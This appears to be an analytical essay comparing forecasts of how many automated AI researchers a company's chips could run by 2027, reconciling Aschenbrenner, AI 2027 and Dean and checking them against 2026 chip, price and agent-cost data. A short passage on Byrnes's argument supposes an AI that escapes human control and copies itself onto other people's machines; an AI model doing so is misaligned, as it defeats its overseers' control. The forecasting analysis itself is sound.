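The rates Epoch AI takes from METR's tests depend on how much a model has to write to finish a job, so they can be wrong and will change as models improve. Compared with 13.3 tokens per second, they imply an ability factor of about 0.5 to 0.05. A METR rate already includes the model's false starts, so applying a separate ability adjustment would count them twice.

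The coders in *AI 2027* also fall within the METR range. With four copies per coder, they write about 53 tokens for each second of a top engineer's work. If Aschenbrenner had used that rate instead of 1.7, the chips he assigns to research would support 2.6 million researchers rather than 100 million.

The number of tokens assumed for a given amount of useful work can change a forecast's conclusion as well as its headline figure. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* describes this number as poorly measured. Its author cut the estimate for a working day about 14-fold, which meant AI would have to do far more work before electricity became a serious limit. In the revised version, the scenario of most concern therefore changed from AI doing work equivalent to about 3% of the world's labour to 50%.

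### From 100 million researchers to 200,000 copies

The two best-known detailed forecasts for 2027 differ 500-fold. Aschenbrenner expects 100 million automated researchers, while *AI 2027* forecasts 200,000 copies in March of that year. Six factors account for the whole difference.

| Factor | Aschenbrenner | *AI 2027* | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's chips, in H100-equivalents | 10 million | 7 million | × 1.4 |
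| Compute share | 50% | 6% | × 8.3 |
| Tokens per second from each H100-equivalent | 28 | 190 | ÷ 6.9 |
| Human token rate, per second | 1.7 | 13.3 | × 8 |
| Unit of the headline | Human-equivalents | Copies at 30 times human speed | × 30 |
| Rounding | 83 million to 100 million | None | × 1.2 |
| **Headline** | **100 million** | **200,000** | **× 500** |

The differences in chip count and output per chip nearly cancel. Aschenbrenner assigns about 12 times as many chips to researchers as Dean's forecast does, but each chip produces about a seventh as many tokens, so his total output is only 1.7 times larger. By the last quarter of 2027, Dean's forecast has the larger output, by a factor of 1.9. The human token rate and the unit used for the headline figure together contribute a factor of 240, and neither depends on the number of chips or their performance.

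The sevenfold difference in tokens per chip combines a difference in model size with a difference in useful arithmetic per chip. If *AI 2027*'s model uses 2.5 trillion parameters for each token, as in one of Dean's example designs, and GPT-4 Turbo uses 500 billion, each of Dean's tokens takes five times as much computation. His chips still produce about seven times as many tokens, so they must do about 34 times as much useful arithmetic as Aschenbrenner's. Some of this gap comes from specialised chips and less precise arithmetic, and some probably comes from Aschenbrenner's use of a retail price. With Dean's efficiency and GPT-4 Turbo's size, Aschenbrenner's estimate of 100 million would have been more than 3 billion.

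The factor of 30 for speed also depends on how a company chooses to run its chips. Aschenbrenner's research chips could run 17 million copies at 5 times the rate he assumes for a human. With the arrangement he proposes for faster work, they could run fewer than 200,000 at 125 times that rate. With the same chips, his company could therefore have either 85 times as many copies as the company in *AI 2027* or slightly fewer copies than that company.

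### One developer's chips or the world's

Most of the estimates count a single company's chips. In a comment on *Counting AGIs*, Steven Byrnes argues that this is often the wrong population to estimate, because AI that could do any remote job would soon run on most of the world's chips.

His main argument is that a company whose AI can replace highly skilled workers, including people who found companies, could outbid every other customer for rented chips, because it could turn them directly into revenue. It could then use the profits to rent more chips until it had filled the world's data centres. If two companies had such AI, they would bid against each other, but the chips would run AI workers whichever company won.

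Byrnes also describes routes that don't depend on a company's business plan. The model's file could leak onto the internet, where anyone with suitable hardware could run it. An AI that had escaped human control could copy itself onto other people's machines. Competitors and open-source developers could also catch up within months.

The study counts only one developer's chips because competing companies would already be using the others, and a government project would keep its model on secure machines. It suggests multiplying the population by the number of successful projects, for example by two if the United States and China each have one.

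Byrnes's reply to the competition argument is persuasive if the AI is cheap enough to run, because his auction works only if a copy earns more than its chips cost to rent. A worker that used $3,000 of computation an hour, as in Greenblatt's example of the first AI experts, could outbid other customers for chips only if its work were unusually valuable. As companies deployed more copies, chip rents would rise and the wages each copy could earn would probably fall, so companies might stop adding copies before AI workers occupied every chip.

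Byrnes accepts that a government or a cautious company might keep its AI on its own machines. He thinks this matters mainly if the developer quickly uses its lead to do something decisive. Otherwise, he expects the AI to spread after a few months. This is a problem for the study, which focuses especially on a period of years in which AI stays at about human level. The longer that period lasts, the less likely it is that one developer's chips will set the limit. A government could also give a developer more chips. In *AI 2027*, the White House prepares a plan to take over rival companies' data centres, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%.

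In Dean's forecast, the leading company has 15% to 20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2027, so counting all of that power would increase the estimated number of AI workers five- to sevenfold. Dean also projects that OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta and China's national effort will use about 77% of the world's AI chips to develop and run advanced AI. If all six reached human-level AI within a few months of one another, they could achieve much of that increase on the chips they already used, without an auction.

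The difference is much larger for an estimate that starts from a training run. Byrnes would divide the world's computing power by 10^14 FLOP/s per brain, which gives 1 billion workers if Dean's 100 million H100-equivalents run at their full rated speed. That is about 2,200 times the 449,000 that the study's brain method gives for 2027. Byrnes's lower FLOP/s figure for the brain accounts for a factor of 10, and the choice of chips accounts for the remaining factor of 220. He would also include home computers, because he doesn't expect human-level AI to be a language model. Home computers would be much less useful for a model that takes up several terabytes of memory.

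Which chips to count depends on the purpose of the estimate. One developer's chips are the better basis for estimating how fast that company could do research in the weeks after it builds human-level AI. The world's chips matter more for estimating the effect on jobs a year later, or how much computing power an escaped AI could eventually use.

### Ranking the inputs

The ranking changes almost completely when the forecasts are for the same year. The table compares each input's range across the published estimates with its range between Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027*, including Dean's forecast for late 2027. For estimates based on training runs, the chip counts assume that chips run at their full rated speed.

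| Input | Factor across all the estimates | Factor between the 2027 forecasts | Main source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips counted | 10,000 | 1.5 | Forecast date |
| Human token rate | 170 | 8 | Definition up to 13.3 tokens per second, fact above it |
| Tokens per chip | 100 | 9 | Fact |
| Copies or human-equivalents | 100 | 50 | Definition |
| Compute share | 17 | 8 | Definition |
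| Running time behind a copy-year total | 12 | None | Definition |
| Length of the working day | 4 | None | Definition |

The number of chips varies more than any other input, but only because the estimates are for different dates. Davidson counts the chips that trained GPT-4, while Karnofsky imagines a training run around 2036. Forecasters who assume the same date use nearly the same number of chips. At the growth rate Dean expects for the leading company, that number increases tenfold in less than two years.

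The largest difference between the 2027 forecasts is whether the headline figure counts copies or human-equivalents. This is purely a matter of definition, since multiplying the number of copies by the speed multiple gives the number of human-equivalents. The difference in compute share is also mostly a matter of definition. *AI 2027*'s 6% describes a company's automated research staff, while Karnofsky's 100% describes the most copies that the chips could run, so both could be true of the same company.

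The factual disagreements are about how many tokens a chip can generate and how many tokens a job takes. More information could settle both, but both numbers vary by model. Tokens per chip depend on the model's size and on how efficiently the chips run it. The hundredfold range across all the estimates comes entirely from Davidson's assumption that GPT-6 would have 100 times as many parameters as GPT-4.

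How quickly computation per token rises with training compute matters more for later dates. The study expects the largest training run in 2027 to use about 185 times as much compute as GPT-4's. Under the Chinchilla rule, each token would then take about 14 times as much computation, so assuming that computation per token stays flat makes the estimated population about 14 times larger. By 2030 the difference is a factor of 95. From 2027 to 2030, the estimated population grows 49-fold if computation per token stays flat, but only sevenfold under the Chinchilla rule.

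### Inputs that move together

When inputs normally change together, drawing a random value for each from its own error range and multiplying the values gives misleading results.

Training compute and model size are the clearest example. The study's 2027 training run uses 3.9 × 10^27 FLOP. If the run lasts 100 days, the model's size follows the Chinchilla rule and a human works at 10 tokens per second, the chips used for training could run about 4 million human-speed copies. If the real run were ten times larger or smaller, the model would be about 3.2 times larger or smaller.

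| Treatment of model size | Lowest population | Highest population |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with training compute | 1.25 million | 12.5 million |
| Varies separately by a factor of 3.2 | 125,000 | 125 million |

The range is tenfold when the two inputs change together and a thousandfold when they vary separately. Varying them separately includes a company that has ten times as many chips but trains a smaller model, and one that has a tenth of the chips but trains a larger model. The first case is possible if developers put most of their computation into longer training or distillation. An error range should include it for that reason, not because the inputs varied independently in a spreadsheet.

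Some links between inputs widen the range. A developer might reach human-level ability with a smaller training run by letting the model think for longer. If the run were ten times smaller and the model needed ten times as many tokens for each job, the 1.25 million copies in the table would do the work of only 125,000 people. In his 2023 report on takeoff speeds, Davidson expected that AI would first become able to do every task by using a huge amount of computation for each worker, so the AI workforce would initially be smaller than the human one.

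Longer reasoning also affects estimates based on usage. If Epoch AI raised its assumed tokens per ChatGPT message because GPT-5 was reasoning for longer, it would probably have to raise its assumed tokens per hour of work too. Doubling both would leave the number of workers unchanged. An error range that varied them separately would include many combinations in which the model reasons at length to answer a message but hardly at all to do a job.

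Byrnes argues that the running cost affects the number of chips used. A worker that is cheap to run allows more copies on each chip and also gives its owner a reason to rent more chips, so a tenfold fall in running cost could increase the population much more than tenfold. The developer might not even use all its existing chips for expensive workers, because serving paying customers or running experiments could be a better use of them.

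## Checking the disputed inputs against measurements

By late 2026, companies had built enough chips and used enough AI agents to test several of these inputs. The chip forecasts were accurate. But the price and usage data mostly lower the estimated number of workers those chips could run, because a useful agent needs far more computation than the most optimistic estimates assumed.

### Chips

Dean expected the world to have 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then. About 16 million were running if chips take three months to install, or about 12 million if they take six.

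Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the most recent year of data. In the table, a dagger (†) marks a figure extrapolated from growth rates.

| H100-equivalents | Dean's forecast | Estimate from 2026 data |
|---|---|---|
| World, end of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million sold, 12 to 16 million running |
| World, end of 2026 | 40 million | 52 million sold† |
| Leading company, average in 2025 | 1 million | 0.9 million† |
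| Leading company, average in 2026 | 4 million | 3.8 million† |
| Leading company, end of 2027 | 15 to 20 million | 20 million† |

The company figures are for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Google DeepMind may have had more, since its interval is 1 to 2.5 million. The 2026 average is based on OpenAI's computing power quadrupling again, as Epoch AI expects. OpenAI plans to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9. Twelve gigawatts would power about 20 million H100-equivalents if chips keep getting about a third more efficient each year.

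These numbers are uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database counts delivered chips at their rated speed, and most of its uncertainty intervals span a factor of about two. But Dean's forecasts would still be close if the true figures were 30% higher or lower. Aschenbrenner's implied 10 million H100-equivalents for one company in 2027 also looks realistic, since OpenAI would pass that number in the spring at its recent growth rate.

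The chip data therefore give little reason to raise or lower the forecasts for a single company. They matter more to Byrnes's argument for counting the whole world's chips. OpenAI had only about a ninth of the chips running at the end of 2025, so counting all of them would have multiplied its potential workforce by nine. This factor should shrink as the leading companies' share of computing power grows. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

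Estimates based on future training runs may date those runs too late. Epoch AI finds that training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. If fivefold growth continues, Steinhardt's 10^28 FLOP run would come in 2027 instead of 2030, and Karnofsky's 10^30 FLOP run in about 2030 instead of 2036.

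The second date is doubtful. Once the leading companies use most of the world's chips, they can keep quadrupling their computing power only if annual investment in AI, already approaching $1 trillion, more than doubles every year. Grok 4 also used only half the computation that Dean expected of a leading model by May 2025, though companies publish so little about recent training runs that larger ones may exist.

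H100-equivalents are becoming a worse guide to how many agents the chips can run. Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold on a measure that includes memory and communication between chips. Each H100-equivalent could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. This increase raises any estimate that assumes a fixed number of workers per unit of arithmetic. It also supports Dean's assumption that companies would buy chips with unusually fast memory for their AI researchers.

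### Prices

Aschenbrenner's estimate depends on the best model of 2027 costing about as much per token as GPT-4 Turbo, which cost $30 per million output tokens. Prices have risen somewhat. The programmer Simon Willison reports in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that Anthropic and OpenAI both released new frontier models at higher API prices in April 2026. They also began charging large customers those prices instead of giving them steep discounts.

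Epoch AI calculates that $300, the reported daily allowance of some Apple engineers, buys about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. That is $60 per million, which probably includes the cost of input tokens. At that price, Aschenbrenner's 100 million researchers would fall to 50 million. This correction is much smaller than the tenfold one implied by the Chinchilla rule, so his assumption that prices would stay level has held up fairly well.

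But prices can change even when chip performance doesn't. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the supply from a model of fixed size grows only 3.4-fold. Chip rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Aschenbrenner's estimate stays the same if a shortage raises chip rents and token prices equally, but falls if only token prices rise, even though the chips still produce as much text as before.

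By contrast, Epoch AI found that the price of a fixed level of ability fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. A company content with last year's level of ability can therefore run about 13 times as many copies for the same money. This doesn't apply to the AI researchers in Aschenbrenner's estimate, which run on the best model available.

Greenblatt's estimate depends on how fast the price of a fixed level of AI ability falls. If the price fell 13-fold a year instead of 50-fold, his 20,000 AI experts would become 260,000 in a year, and reaching a million would take about 18 months.

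Cheaper tokens haven't led OpenAI's researchers to spend less. A chart that Willison describes shows the median researcher using about $50 worth of AI agents a day in April 2026, $150 in June and July, and $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

### Tokens and money per unit of work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) provides the best evidence about what agents cost in real research. It values each researcher's use of coding agents at API prices. By mid-August, the median member of the research organisation used more than $600 worth a day, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000 worth. For every eight-hour day a person worked, the organisation ran agents for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days.

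These figures imply that running one agent cost at least about $38 an hour. Even if everyone below the median had spent nothing, average spending would have been at least $940 a day. Dividing that by 3.1 gives about $300 for eight hours of one agent's running time. The table compares the hourly figure with the hourly costs behind the population estimates. A dagger marks a derived figure.

| Worker | Cost per hour | What the hour buys |
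|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's automated researcher | $0.18 | An hour of thinking at human speed |
| GPT-5 on software tasks, Epoch AI | $1 to $10 | A task that takes a person an hour |
| One copy in *AI 2027*, March 2027 | $2.80† | An hour of running at 30 times human speed |
| OpenAI's research agents, August 2026 | At least $38† | An hour of running at the model's normal speed |
| Greenblatt's first AI expert | $3,000 | An hour of work by one AI expert |

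The rows are not exactly comparable, because an agent may do several hours of human work in one hour or waste the hour on a failed attempt. But an OpenAI agent would have to do more than 200 hours of human work every hour to be as efficient as Aschenbrenner's researcher. The gap comes mainly from the token rate he assumes for a human.

The figure for *AI 2027* comes from Dean's budget, in which the company spends $20 billion on computation in the first quarter of 2027 and 6% of that spending runs 200,000 copies. OpenAI's agents cost about 14 times as much per hour. If half of the API price is profit, the ratio falls to about seven. Seven more months of falling prices could reduce it to less than two if the company kept using agents only as capable as August's. But the scenario's copies are meant to be much more capable, and they write about four times as fast as current models.

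The number of tokens a given job takes is harder to find out. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's median researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the increase was 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department. These are increases in total use. Part of the growth comes from longer assignments, since the share of individual users who gave the agent at least one task worth more than eight hours of an expert's time rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. The number of tokens per hour of human work could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

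The cost data suggest an upper limit on how many tokens a running agent writes. At $60 per million output tokens, $300 would buy 5 million. An agent would have to write about 170 tokens per second to produce that many in eight hours. Leading models usually write more slowly than that, so much of the money probably pays for reading long files. An agent that wrote 100 tokens per second without pausing would produce 2.9 million tokens in eight hours. That is well within the range of 800,000 to 8 million per working day that Epoch AI derived from METR's tasks, and 12 times the 240,000 it derived from thinking speed. The evidence therefore lowers estimates that treat one model token as equal to one token of human thought. It fits better with Epoch AI's figure of 7 million digital workers, which is close to what the METR tasks imply.

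Failed attempts also use tokens, and agents are failing less often. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents finish research tasks without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If a researcher restarted each failed attempt and every attempt had the same chance of success, a task in the longer group would have taken nearly eight attempts on average in March and about three in October. The tokens needed per finished task would have fallen by more than 60%, even if each attempt used as many as before. Some tasks will fail every time, so the real reduction is probably smaller. Success also varies by the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs models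 for users, so a single number of tokens per hour can't represent both.

Even agents that complete their tasks aren't yet the kind of worker most of the estimates describe. In OpenAI's September data, a human had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and agents spent very few of their tokens on high-level planning. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page lists a November 2026 test of six models on Epoch AI's own work, in which none met its standard for an employee.

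### Output speed

Leading models write about 100 tokens per second, the rate used in the March 2026 estimate of the world's digital employees. This is three times the speed in Amodei's footnote and half the speed of Aschenbrenner's fast researchers. It is also ten times Davidson's token rate for humans, so current models reach the bottom of Amodei's range of 10 to 100 times human speed if a model's writing speed is compared with a person's thinking speed.

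The 400 tokens per second in *AI 2027* is four times faster, but probably achievable. Epoch AI found a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds each time a model takes a step, which limits a copy to about 200 steps per second, however few copies share the chips. Operators can get more than one token from each step through speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them together. The best versions roughly triple the speed, to a maximum of around 600 tokens per second. The scenario's copies are below this limit in March 2027, but the 670 tokens per second it gives for September would need faster hardware.

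If the copies ran slower than forecast, total work might not fall, because the same chips could run more of them. How fast a copy completes tasks is less certain than how fast it writes. A copy that stops halfway through a long task has to wait for a person to notice and correct it, and faster chips don't shorten that wait.

### The share of chips for AI researchers

OpenAI's spending data also allow a rough check of Dean's assumption that the leading company would use 4% of its computation for research automation in 2026 and 6% in 2027. Suppose, for illustration, that the research organisation has 2,000 members. At $940 each per day, they used at least $1.9 million worth of agents a day in August. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computation in 2026, or $137 million a day, so the agents' share was at least 1.4% at API prices. If half of the API price is profit, their share of the chips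 was at least about 0.7%.

That share was rising quickly. Emberson analysed the same spending data in October in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Two or three more doublings after August would raise the minimum from 0.7% to between 3% and 6%. Dean's figures are therefore plausible, but a share that doubles every month could soon far exceed them. An exact figure would require the company's own records of which chips run which jobs.

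Other parts of Dean's split look less accurate. He assumed that serving customers would take 30% of the leading company's computation in 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that it took about half of OpenAI's. He also put research experiments at 4% in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that research and development took more than half of OpenAI's computation that year, and that most of this went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. This implies that experiments used at least a quarter of OpenAI's computation. Some of the difference may come from how Dean and Epoch AI define an experiment.

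This evidence weakens Aschenbrenner's estimate more, because he leaves no chips for customers. His 100 million AI researchers use half of the company's chips. If customers used half and the company split the rest equally between experiments and AI researchers, the researchers would have a quarter of the chips and their number would fall to 50 million, even before any change in price or token rate.

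Monitoring also takes more computation than Dean assumed. He estimated that checking the AI researchers' work would add about 5% to the computation needed to run them. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, reports that OpenAI put the figure at roughly 20% in August. If the same chips must both run and monitor the researchers, the higher figure reduces the number of copies by about an eighth.

An episode at OpenAI in August suggests that the end of a training run wouldn't necessarily free chips for AI workers. New security rules limited where staff could run Astra, and in the following week the chips assigned to that class of model in the training jobs OpenAI analysed fell by 59%. Work on other models expanded to use about 85% of the freed capacity. This weakens the assumption that training compute would be reused to run AI workers, at least for estimates of how many copies a company would choose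 to run, because AI workers would have to compete with other training jobs and experiments.

The number of agents running at once was still small in August. The 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work per researcher, spread over 24 hours, amount to about one agent running at any moment, or 2,000 across the illustrative organisation. In *AI 2027*, the company runs 200,000 copies by March 2027. Seven monthly doublings would close that hundredfold gap, but at August's cost per agent, the larger workforce would cost at least $188 million a day at API prices. Over a year, that would exceed what OpenAI planned to spend on all its computation in 2026. A research workforce of that size would require much cheaper agents as well as more chips.
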